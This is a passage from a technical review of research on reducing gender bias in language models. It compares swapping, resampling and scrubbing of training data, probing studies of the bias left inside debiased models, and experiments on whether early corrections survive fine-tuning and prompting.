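| Resampling, by repeating examples | 6.16 | 0.81 | 95.7% |
| Resampling, by dropping examples | 5.26 | 0.60 | 95.0% |
| Reweighting | 4.63 | 0.38 | 95.5% |
| Reweighting and swapping | 4.60 | 0.15 | 95.8% |

Swapping removed about nine tenths of the causal gap but reduced the statistical gap by no more than the variation between training runs, as one would expect if the biographies contain many proxies for gender. Reweighting reduced the statistical gap much more, and combining it with swapping gave good results on both gaps. Even the best combination left more than half of the original statistical gap.

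They also tested a version of ALBERT pretrained with Webster and colleagues' swapping. After ordinary fine-tuning on the biographies, both of its gaps were slightly larger than standard ALBERT's.

On toxic comments, the two measures showed bias in opposite directions. The untreated BERT flagged comments about women 2.8 points less often than comments about men (the statistical gap), but changing a comment about a man into one about a woman made a flag 0.9 points more likely (the causal gap). Part of the statistical gap reflects a real difference in the training data, where about 10% of comments about women were toxic, compared with 12% of those about men. Resampling by dropping examples lowered the statistical gap to 1.5 points but raised the causal gap to 1.7. Swapping lowered the causal gap to 0.25, but the statistical gap was 3.0. Either method could therefore look like a success or a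 failure if only one measure were reported. Combining them lowered the statistical gap to 1.9 and the causal gap to 0.1.

### Swapping with added context

The latest version of swapping uses a larger language model to improve the copies. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on plain swapped sentences makes a model worse at language. Their program swaps the gendered words, and Llama 3 8B then rewrites each sentence with more context. Some of the rewritten texts are too hard for the small model that will train on them. To filter these out, the program collects several rephrasings of each text, checks how widely their meanings differ, and drops the 30% of texts with the most uncertain meaning.

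Parihar and colleagues tested five small models: BERT, DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The stereotype score in the table is the percentage of cases where a model ranks a stereotypical statement above one that goes against the stereotype, so an unbiased model would score 50. The language score is the percentage where it ranks a meaningful statement above a meaningless one.

| | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language | GPT-2, stereotype | GPT-2, language |
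|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Plain swapping | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Swapping with context | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

The new method improves on plain swapping mainly in language. It lowered BERT's language score by about one point, compared with 11 for plain swapping. It reduced bias only slightly more than plain swapping did in both models, and BERT kept more than three quarters of its original preference for stereotypes.

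These are internal measures. Parihar and colleagues ran behavioural tests only on BERT and GPT-2, after further training on three tasks. The new method beat plain swapping for BERT on sentence similarity and otherwise did about as well. The study didn't test race, religion or genders other than male and female, and the largest Llama model it debiased has only about a billion parameters. Llama 3 8B could also introduce its own stereotypes in the context it adds, and these scores can't separate that effect from the rest.

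### What a test of the targeted bias can show

If a test changes the same words as the training data, a good score shows that the model has stopped relying on those words. The score is informative because some methods fail such tests, as single-word replacement did in some of the languages Zmigrod and colleagues studied. A good score is also what a user needs if they worry that "Mr" or "Mrs" on an application will decide the outcome.

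As in the example of the surgeons and nurses, the score doesn't measure how the model uses the rest of the text. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple program that guesses a person's occupation by adding up a weight for each word in the biography, regardless of order. They set the weights of all the listed gender words to zero, so the program couldn't use them. The causal gap was then exactly zero for every occupation, the best possible score on a swap test, but the program still recognised women and men at different rates for most occupations.

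## Probing studies of what remains inside debiased models

A model can pass a test that swaps "he" and "she" while its representations still contain plenty of gender information, which later training may pick up. Researchers use probes to look for this information. They have found nearly as much of it in some debiased models as before debiasing, and much less in others. The results also depend on whether the probe reads the gender of a person in a text or the stereotype associated with a word like "nurse".

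### The gender direction

The worry that debiasing only hides bias goes back to work on word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector, or list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed to measure a word's bias along a "gender direction", the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". If all vectors have length one, the bias of a word $w$ is

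$$\vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she}).$$

A positive value means the word is closer to "he", and a negative value means it is closer to "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues edited the vectors to make this value zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen". Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead changed the training objective so that most of the gender information collects in the last number of each vector, which users can drop.

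Both methods do well by this measure. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender in the rest of the vector. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and used a program to sort their vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on the vectors of 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

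| | Editing the vectors, before → after | Changing the training objective, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the words' original gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier recovers the words' original gender | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

The bias survives because these methods mostly change how a word relates to "he" and "she" and hardly affect its relation to other words. After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could learn to prefer one such group of words over another without using any pronouns.

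These results may not carry over to data rebalancing, because neither method changed the training text. The test words also make the task easy. They include "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose connection with women isn't just a stereotype, so no sensible method would remove it completely.

### Swapping names as well

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues trained word embeddings on news articles and on Wikipedia, and compared several kinds of swapping with Bolukbasi's edit. They found that Lu and colleagues' method of swapping left the clusters largely in place.

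One reason is that Lu and colleagues' program leaves texts about named people unchanged. If a text says of Tom, "He is a successful and powerful executive", that text enters the training data twice in its original form. This strengthens the link between "he" and "executive".

Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore swapped first names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names for each gender from US Social Security records and matched each male name with a female one that was about as common and about as typical of its gender. Both criteria matter because swapping "John" for "Taylor", a name that both men and women have, would often achieve nothing, and a very rare female name would just take over John's male contexts. They also tried changing each document with a probability of one half instead of adding a changed copy, which keeps the word counts more natural.

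They scored the clusters for purity, which is 1 if the clusters match gender perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. With names included, swapping lowered purity by 58% on the news articles and 39% on Wikipedia, an average of 49%, which was far more than any other method. When they gave Bolukbasi's edit the same list of names, purity fell by only 11% and 1%, so the longer word list can't explain the difference.

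Swapping also did less damage. The edited vectors often failed on harmless analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On the news articles, even the best version of the edit got 27.1% of these analogies wrong, compared with 9.3% for untreated vectors. Swapping, by contrast, reduced the error rate.

A classifier could still recover the original gender of 88.9% of the biased words in the Wikipedia vectors. Changing the data had weakened the pattern without removing it. Hall Maudslay and colleagues doubt that complete removal should be the aim. "Engineer" and "car" are both stereotypically male, but there is also a good reason for their vectors to be close.

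### Measuring how easily a probe reads gender

Language models represent a word differently in each sentence, so researchers can't inspect just one vector per word. The fullest study of data rebalancing in such models is *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, by Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022). Accuracy alone can mislead because a probe with enough examples may just memorise them, so they measured how easily a probe can learn to read gender.

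Their measure, compression, comes from the theory of sending messages. Suppose two people both have a model's representations of $N$ biographies, and one of them has to tell the other the gender of each person. Without the representations, this takes one bit per person. With them, the sender can proceed in batches:

1. Send the genders for a small first batch, at one bit each.
2. Both people train the same probe on the genders sent so far.
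3. Use the probe's predictions to encode the next batch. If the probe gives probability $p$ to the correct gender, sending it costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
4. Retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until the end.

Let $n_i$ be the number of genders sent after batch $i$, $p_i$ the probe trained on them, $r_j$ the representation of biography $j$ and $z_j$ the person's gender. With $S$ batches, the total cost is

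$$L = n_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=n_i+1}^{n_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(z_j \mid r_j), \qquad \text{compression} = \frac{N}{L}.$$

A compression of 1 means the representations did not help the probe predict gender. A compression of 4 means encoding each gender label took a quarter of a bit on average, which is only possible if the probe learned to predict gender from few examples.

### Retraining the last layer

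Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from the almost 400,000 biographies used in *Bias in Bios*, with original, resampled and scrubbed versions of the data. For each occupation, they computed the statistical gap between women and men, then correlated these gaps with the share of women in the occupation. A high correlation means that the model predicts occupations better for women where women are common and better for men where men are common.

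The researchers then tested whether the debiasing was superficial. They froze the fine-tuned RoBERTa so that its representations couldn't change, and replaced only the last layer, which predicts an occupation from a representation. They trained the new layer on the original, biased data. If debiasing had removed the gender information from the representations, the new layer should have had little of it to use.

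| Data for fine-tuning | Compression | Correlation, before → after retraining | Sum of all gaps, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 |
| Resampling, by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 |
| Resampling, by repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 |

Dropping examples looked like by far the best method until the last layer was replaced and retrained. The correlation then rose from 0.32 to 0.70, not far below the untreated model's 0.78 after the same retraining. Compression was hardly lower than in the untreated model, which was an early sign that this would happen. Orgad and colleagues call the debiasing primarily cosmetic, which is a little too strong given that about two fifths of the improvement in the sum of all gaps survived.

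In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained only a last layer on top of the public RoBERTa, without fine-tuning the model itself. The correlation was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 when they dropped examples to balance the data. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. The representations were identical in both cases, so all of this debiasing took place in the last layer.

As with the surgeons and nurses, gender no longer helps to predict an occupation once the data are balanced, so a last layer can ignore it without losing accuracy. Nothing pushes the model to delete the information, though. When a new last layer is trained on the original data, gender is useful again, and the layer uses it.

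Repeating examples to balance the data made gender much easier to extract from the model's internal representations, and after retraining the model was more biased than if it had never been debiased. Orgad and colleagues suggest that seeing the same few female surgeons repeatedly may encourage a model to learn the correlations that debiasing is meant to remove.

Scrubbing, by contrast, removed the most gender information but had only a small, though lasting, effect on behaviour. A probe could still identify gender from the scrubbed model's representations with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the original data. To find out how, Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess gender from the words in scrubbed biographies. Some of the words that revealed gender, such as "software" and "children", reflect differences in the jobs and lives described. But even among nurses, "midwife"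 pointed to women, while "emergency" and "forces" pointed to men. These words are proxies for gender, and scrubbing leaves their correlation with occupation in the data.

### Why swapping lasted longer

Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa for coreference resolution. Here they compared swapping with removing names, and measured bias as the difference between the model's score, out of 100, on WinoBias sentences that fit a stereotype and its score on sentences that go against it.

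| Data for fine-tuning | Compression | Gap, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.98 | 6.63 → 6.07 |
| Removing names | 2.07 | 7.26 → 7.42 |
| Swapping | 1.50 | 2.30 → 3.67 |
| Swapping and removing names | 1.54 | 2.42 → 2.86 |

Swapping reduced the gap from 6.63 to 2.30, and retraining raised it only to 3.67. More than half of the improvement survived, and about three quarters did when names were also removed. Compression had also fallen, so part of the change was in the representations.

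The difference in tasks may explain why this correction went deeper than dropping biographies. A model that predicts occupations can safely ignore gender in its last layer, but a model that resolves pronouns needs gender to infer that "she" probably isn't the king. To stop linking "she" to the nurse rather than the doctor, the pronoun model has to change its representations of "nurse" and "doctor".

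The probes were also trained to predict different things. For the biographies, the probe predicted the person's gender. For coreference, Orgad and colleagues hid the pronouns and trained the probe to predict the stereotypical gender of the profession, then tested it on professions left out of its training data. Lower compression on this second task is fairly direct evidence of a weaker stereotype.

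Orgad and colleagues tested swapping only on coreference and resampling only on the biographies. Because the task and the method changed together, the comparison doesn't prove that swapping generally goes deeper than resampling.

### Balanced pictures

Image models also retained gender information after their training data was balanced. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained a network to recognise activities such as cooking and lifting in photographs. They then trained a second program, called an attacker, to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman using only the network's scores for the activities.

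With the original photographs, an attacker that saw the network's scores guessed a person's gender correctly 76.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues then dropped photographs until each activity had as many men as women. An attacker that saw only the correct labels was now right 54% of the time, little better than chance, but the one that saw the network's scores was still right 74.8% of the time.

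They also compared each network with a hypothetical one that is equally accurate but makes its mistakes at random. The real network's scores revealed 20.5 percentage points more about gender before balancing and 21.6 points more after. In a second dataset, for object recognition, the gaps were 9.9 and 10.4 points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to features that nobody labelled. Suppose a dataset has as many pictures of men cooking as of women cooking, and children often appear in them. The network may learn that children are a sign of cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the network will then predict cooking too often in pictures of women. This is an example in real photographs of the second-cue problem from the theory of balancing.

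The problem is probably smaller than the extra 20 points suggest. The attacker got detailed scores from the network but only yes-or-no labels from the data, and detailed scores can reveal more even without any bias. The comparison between 76.9% and 74.8% avoids this issue because the attacker saw scores both times, and it shows that balancing barely changed how much the scores revealed.

Changing the training procedure reduced the excess more than rebalancing the data did. When Wang and colleagues penalised the network for representations from which a classifier could predict gender, the excess fell from 20.5 to 6.6 points on the original photographs, and performance fell by about two points. On the balanced photographs, the same penalty reduced the excess to 4.6 points.

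### Swapping during pretraining

The models that Webster and colleagues pretrained on swapped text are a good test case because the swapping shaped them from the beginning. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) trained a probe to tell male from female using the models' representations of openly gendered words, such as "she", "mother" and "king". They then applied it to words that are gendered only by stereotype, such as "nurse" and "engineer", in sentences without openly gendered words. If the probe's guesses match the stereotypes more than half the time, the model represents nurses as somewhat female and engineers as somewhat male.

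The guesses matched 83% of the time in the standard ALBERT and 63% in the version pretrained on swapped text. In BERT, the figure fell only from 78% to 75%, yet BERT had improved more than ALBERT on Webster and colleagues' sentence similarity test. So swapping seems to have changed ALBERT's representations a good deal, while in BERT it seems to have mostly improved scores on the targeted tests. It is unclear why the two models differ.

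Tokpo and colleagues also tested two methods that don't change the training text. One retrains a model to make its representations of stereotyped words unrelated to those of gendered words. The other removes a gender direction from the finished model's representations, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for word embeddings. The table gives the results for BERT on two common internal measures and on the probe. Confidence is how far the probe's score is, on average, from the neutral value of 0.5. For an unbiased model, the probe's accuracy would be 50% and every other measure would be zero.

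| | Word association test | Gap-filling score | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.68 | 1.30 | 78% | 0.20 |
| Pretraining on swapped text | 1.15 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.16 |
| Retraining the representations | 0.26 | 1.65 | 62% | 0.16 |
| Removing a gender direction | 1.68 | 0.51 | 76% | 0.02 |

The measures give conflicting results. Retraining the representations greatly improved results on the association test but made the gap-filling score worse, while removing a gender direction greatly improved the gap-filling score but had no effect on the association test. The probe's two scores also conflict, since after the gender direction was removed, the probe made almost no confident predictions but was right nearly as often as before. A later classifier can still learn from a weak signal if it is consistently correct.

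Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used compression to compare swapping during pretraining with swapping afterwards. They used a probe to predict people's gender from biographies at every layer of several models. In the final layer of the large version of BERT, compression was 23.08. Pretraining with swapping lowered it to 11.98, but further training on swapped text after pretraining lowered it only to 20.34. Swapping during pretraining was clearly better in this case, but this is only one model, and the study covered only encoders, which represent text but don't generate it.

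Tokpo and colleagues found a much smaller drop, from 78% to 75%, in the same kind of model, but their probe measured something different. It detected the stereotype associated with a word, whereas Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's detected the gender of a person whose biography may well contain "she". Together, the results suggest that swapping made a person's gender harder to detect but did little to reduce the stereotypes, which is nearly the opposite of what one would want.

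### Readable is not the same as biased

A model that reads "she" in a biography should represent the person as a woman, because otherwise it couldn't follow the rest of the text. So if a person's gender can be decoded from the model's representations with a probe, that alone isn't evidence of bias.

A probe can extract gender even from a model that has learned nothing. Orgad and colleagues measured a compression of 5.61 for a RoBERTa with random weights, compared with 4.12 for the model they had fine-tuned on the original biographies, and higher compression means gender is easier to extract. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a probe can still find traces of the pronouns. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that fine-tuning models on occupations often pushed compression below the level of random networks. They conclude that much of the bias in such models may come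 from the last layer. Orgad and colleagues' retraining results only partly support this. They trained all the new last layers on the same data, but the sum of the gaps still ranged from 1.99 to 2.59, depending on the representations underneath.

A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found a case of this involving shortcuts rather than social bias. Their models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first, which fails for "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". Mendelson and Belinkov trained the models with objectives that discourage reliance on patterns a weaker model can exploit.

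With one of these objectives, BERT's accuracy on sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 39% to 75%. But a probe could also tell more easily whether the words overlapped, as compression rose from 3.2 to 4.8. Stronger debiasing made the overlap even easier to detect. On another dataset, however, two methods improved accuracy without raising compression.

One possible explanation is that a model has to detect the overlap in order to discount it, much as a recruiter might notice an applicant's gender and take care not to be swayed by it. Mendelson and Belinkov say that more readable bias isn't necessarily bad. Orgad and colleagues found that rebalancing the data sometimes raised compression and sometimes lowered it, and they leave open why social bias and shortcuts behave differently.

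A model can still be unfair when a probe finds little bias in its representations. Scrubbing gave Orgad and colleagues their lowest compression, but the correlation between the gaps and the share of women was still 0.70. In Tokpo and colleagues' study, the ALBERT pretrained on swapped text had much weaker stereotypes in its representations. But after ordinary fine-tuning on biographies, the difference in how well it recognised men's and women's occupations was 14.2 percentage points, compared with 13.8 for the standard ALBERT. A probe is usually a very simple classifier, so it can also miss information that a more complex one would find.

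Retraining the last layer is more informative because it measures what a model does with the information, not just whether the information is there. But it only shows how biased a model becomes when someone reuses it with ordinary, unbalanced data. That matters a lot for a model that many developers will adapt. If a company instead deploys the model with its balanced last layer and never trains it again, the correlation remains 0.32.

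## Experiments on whether an early correction survives later training

Most developers adapt a pretrained language model rather than train one from scratch, either by fine-tuning it on examples of their own task or by writing instructions for it. If the bias a model learns in pretraining carries over into all these uses, whoever pretrains it could remove the bias once and everyone else would benefit. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) called this idea the bias transfer hypothesis. Studies of fine-tuning from 2020 to 2022 gave it little support on the whole, while two studies of large language models from 2025 report more transfer. Training a model on stories about AIs raises a similar question, because the effects have to last through reinforcement learning.

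### Removing bias before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues gave RoBERTa two tasks. In one, it predicted people's occupations from the biographies in *Bias in Bios*, with the pronouns deleted. In the other, it classified almost 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not. Their behavioural measure for the biographies was the share of women in an occupation whom the model classified correctly, divided by the same share for men. For the comments, they measured how much more often the model wrongly flagged a harmless comment if it mentioned one of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

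They also took an internal measure before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the probabilities of sentences like "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse", after adjusting for how likely each pronoun is anyway. For identity terms, they had the model fill in a blank in sentences about each group and scored how negative the words it chose were.

Then they tried four interventions:

- Skip pretraining, so that the model starts fine-tuning with random weights.
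- Add random noise to the pretrained model's word representations.
- Subtract the directions linked to gender from those representations, at up to 50 times the normal strength.
- Change the fine-tuning data, by dropping biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, or by dropping comments that mention the identity terms.

The table shows how closely the behavioural bias after each intervention correlates with that of an ordinary RoBERTa. A value near 1 means the same occupations or groups still fare worst.

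| Intervention | Biographies | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Noise (uniform) | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Noise (Gaussian) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Subtracting gender directions | 0.96 | – |
| Balancing the biographies | 0.94 | – |
| Dropping all comments with identity terms | – | 0.93 |
| Dropping these comments, no pretraining | – | 0.09 |

Subtracting the gender directions lowered the internal measure as intended but barely changed the model's behaviour at any strength. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

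The model without pretraining is even stronger evidence against the hypothesis. It was trained only on the biographies, so it had no earlier stereotypes to carry over, but it still developed nearly the same gaps. It was also less accurate, at 80.4% compared with 86.3%. On this task, even perfectly cleaned pretraining text would probably have made little difference to the gaps. This is consistent with the ALBERT pretrained on swapped text, whose gaps after fine-tuning on biographies were about as large as the standard model's.

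Pretraining mattered more for the comments. Skipping it or adding noise reduced the typical bias modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", didn't shrink and sometimes grew.

### What predicted the remaining bias

To compare the influence of pretraining with that of the fine-tuning data, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

$$\log R_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 I_{m,y,s} + \beta_2 W_y + f_s + c_m$$

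Here $R$ is the ratio of women's to men's correct classifications for occupation $y$ in version $m$ of the model. $I$ is the internal measure, taken with sentence pattern $s$, and $W$ is the share of women among the biographies for that occupation. The terms $f_s$ and $c_m$ account for differences between sentence patterns and between versions. If bias from pretraining were the main cause, $\beta_1$ should be positive and larger than $\beta_2$.

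The opposite happened. Across the pretrained versions, 10 percentage points more women in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio. Lowering the internal measure by 0.3, about as much as debiasing lowered it for nurses, was associated with a change in the ratio of only 0.5%, in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts. In an ordinary RoBERTa, the internal measure alone explained 3% of the variation in the gaps. Adding the share of women in each occupation raised that to 50%.

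For the comments, the internal measure had a clearer effect. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with 3.7% more false alarms. But the fine-tuning data still mattered more. When the share of toxic comments among those mentioning a group was 10 percentage points higher, there were 6.3% more false alarms.

Balancing the fine-tuning data hardly helped either. After Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies, the gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. The correlation would be 1 even if every gap had halved, but they report that the size of the gaps barely changed too. They explain that the share of women is only a proxy for bias in the data. Dropping biographies changes that share without changing how the remaining ones describe people.

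This seems to conflict with the result of Orgad and colleagues, who also used RoBERTa and cut the sum of the gaps by a third by dropping biographies. The pronouns may explain the difference. Orgad and colleagues left pronouns in the biographies they balanced, so the model had an obvious cue it could stop using. Steed and colleagues had deleted the pronouns beforehand, which left only subtler cues.

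The comments show that pretraining can matter a lot when the fine-tuning data don't cover a subject. After the researchers removed every comment with an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model kept nearly the same biases and even classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The model without pretraining no longer showed these biases at all. Steed and colleagues suspect RoBERTa had learned from the web that "gay" often appears in insults. However, a small number of comments with such terms was enough to give the model without pretraining the same biases as the pretrained one.

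### Corrections that carried over from a related task

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had more success with an early correction. They also used RoBERTa, but corrected it while fine-tuning it on a first task. They then replaced its last layer and fine-tuned the whole model on a second task without further correction.

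For hate speech, the correction was a penalty for relying on words that name a group:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w,x)^2$$

$\phi(w,x)$ is the change in the model's output when the group word $w$ is removed from the text $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. A model trained this way learns to recognise hate speech without treating "Muslim" as a sign of it. The table shows how unevenly false alarms were spread across groups in 77,000 test sentences, so lower numbers are better. The training posts came from the social network Gab and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

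| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both tasks, no penalty | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both tasks, penalty in the first | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Second task only, with penalty | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The early correction helped in all three cases, but correcting the model during the second task worked much better. When the posts came from two different sites, most of the improvement came from the extra training on hate speech rather than the penalty. For Stormfront followed by Gab, the extra training lowered the score by 6.0 points. The penalty lowered it by another 1.8, less than the variation between runs.

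Toxicity classifiers often flag tweets in African American English by mistake. The early correction raised the share of these tweets that the model did not flag from 78.8% to 81.2%, whereas the direct correction, made during the second task, lowered it to 77.5%.

The results for gender were worse. Jin and colleagues first trained a model on biographies while preventing a second classifier from reading gender from its representations, then trained it on coreference. The resulting model's gap on WinoBias was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 for a model trained on both tasks without the correction. A model not trained on the biographies had a gap of 8.0, so the correction offset only part of the bias that the first task had added.

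Correcting several biases at once was unreliable. With one combination of three corrections, five of six runs produced a model that was poor at coreference.

To explain why a correction might last, Jin and colleagues tracked $\phi$ during the second task. It stayed small, and its gradient, which measures how much it responds to small changes in the model's weights, was also small. The first steps of new training were therefore unlikely to bring the bias back. Jin and colleagues suggest that a correction lasts best when the first round of training ends at a point where improving accuracy and reducing the penalty no longer require conflicting changes to the weights.

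Freezing the model's weights and training only the last layer on the second task reduced bias for Stormfront followed by Gab, but increased it in the two other cases tested. Freezing might be expected to help a correction last even better, but perhaps a frozen model has to rely on simpler patterns.

Steed and colleagues edited the word representations of a general-purpose model before it had learned any task, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the whole model on a task. For hate speech, Jin and colleagues' second task required almost the same judgement as the first, so the model could reuse what it had learned about when to ignore a group word. Steed and colleagues see no contradiction between the results, because both suggest that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. Neither study tested an early correction made by rebalancing text.

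### Bias that returns during fine-tuning

In *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022), Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki debiased seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, each in three ways: further training on text with swapped gender words, removing gender information from the representations, and increasing dropout. All three methods lowered bias on three internal measures. After fine-tuning, the debiased models tended to show less bias than the originals on sentence similarity, but more when classifying biographies or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

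The researchers then measured two of the models and their debiased versions after every 500 steps of fine-tuning. Bias increased on all three tasks, whether or not the model had been debiased. Debiasing held up better on the sentence similarity task. Kaneko and colleagues think this is because that task had only 5,700 training examples, compared with 251,000 for biographies and 393,000 for the third task.

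In their account, models relearn bias from both the texts and the labels. The data for the third task contain 139,575 masculine words and 55,588 feminine ones. A label can add bias to a harmless pair of sentences, for example by marking "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking".

Jin and colleagues used six datasets, four of them about hate speech or toxicity. Kaneko and colleagues object that the study tested only one model and two datasets, both about gender. This is wrong about the number of datasets, but the objection is fair for gender, where the early correction did worst anyway.

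With the originals included, Kaneko and colleagues had 28 models, and they checked whether internal measures could predict which ones would behave worst. They used Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of models that two measures rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. After fine-tuning, $\tau$ ranged from −0.17 to 0.38 across nine combinations of measures, and only the highest value was statistically significant. Even at 0.38, two measures rank a pair of models by bias in the same order only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

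Relearning can't be the only reason for such weak links. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also found no reliable correlation, even though they kept their word representations frozen while training programs on top of them, so the later training couldn't put bias back in. They found the clearest link in English coreference, where the internal test and the task both involve careers, using an embedding method called word2vec. The link disappeared with fastText, which builds word representations partly from fragments, so that "childish" shares part of its representation with "child". This makes one word's bias harder to change, because other words with the same fragments also influence it.

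For English hate speech, the result depended on how they changed the bias. When they edited finished representations, internal bias rose and fell with the gap between the shares of hate speech the program caught against men and against women. When they resampled the training text, the two tended to move in opposite directions. However, they removed less than 5% of the text, so a larger change might have had a clearer effect.

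The link was stronger in a small model that had no later training. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and compared the bias in its input word representations with the bias in its sentence representations. Across 54 occupations, the correlation at the end of training was about 0.6, and debiasing the word representations could lower the bias further along in the model. The sentence measure is only loosely behavioural, because it compares representations instead of scoring decisions.

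### Prompting larger models

All these models are tiny by current standards, and many people now adapt a model just by writing a prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of adaptation in Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The researchers used WinoBias sentences about 40 occupations to measure how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They measured this when the model continued the text, when it answered a multiple-choice question, and when the prompt also included worked examples.

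Across individual occupations, bias before prompting correlated with bias after prompting at 0.94 or higher for every model. Having the model reason step by step didn't weaken the correlation. In a question-answering test of other stereotypes, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but was as low as 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

The size of the bias changed a lot despite these correlations. The larger Llama model's average bias fell from 22% to 10% when it answered multiple-choice questions. The smaller model's bias on sentences with only one correct reading fell from 28% to 7%. Sivakumar and colleagues also gave the smaller model 100 examples that contradict stereotypes, with more examples for the occupations on which it was most biased. Its average bias fell to 15%, from 28% with no examples. The correlation was still 0.91,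 and the model was still most and least biased on the same occupations.

Sivakumar and colleagues describe their results as correlations. Nobody removed a model's bias early and then checked whether its prompted answers improved. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so we should expect some similarity between its answers with and without one.

A smaller comparison in the study covers Mistral and Falcon before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning lowered the average bias from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon. The correlation across occupations was at least 0.98 in both models, so tuning left the pattern of bias from pretraining almost unchanged.

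### An early correction in larger models

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness*, did correct large language models before adapting them. They later revised the study as *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, and the detailed results here come from the revision. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 Mini on questions such as "Who are wealthy?", each with a stereotypical answer $a$ ("men") and an opposite one $b$ ("women"). The training minimises

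$$\lambda_1 \log P(a) - \lambda_2 \log P(b) + \lambda_3 \big(P(a) - P(b)\big)^2 + \lambda_4 K,$$

averaged over the questions. The first two terms make the stereotypical answer less likely and the opposite one more likely. The third pulls the two probabilities together, and $K$ penalises changes to the model's other answers. An older method without the third term overshot badly in Gemma and Phi, which then gave the opposite answer nearly every time.

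Arzaghi and colleagues next fine-tuned the models to predict employment, income and creditworthiness from personal records written as sentences. The table shows the internal gap between the two answers and the gap between men and women in how often the fine-tuned model made a positive prediction. Both gaps are in percentage points, before and after the early correction.

| Model | Internal gap | Employment | Income | Credit |
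|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 56.0 → 5.9 | 5.1 → 4.5 | 30.8 → 30.3 | 5.0 → 11.8 |
| Gemma | 61.4 → 9.2 | 4.7 → 3.9 | 31.3 → 30.3 | 10.7 → 7.8 |
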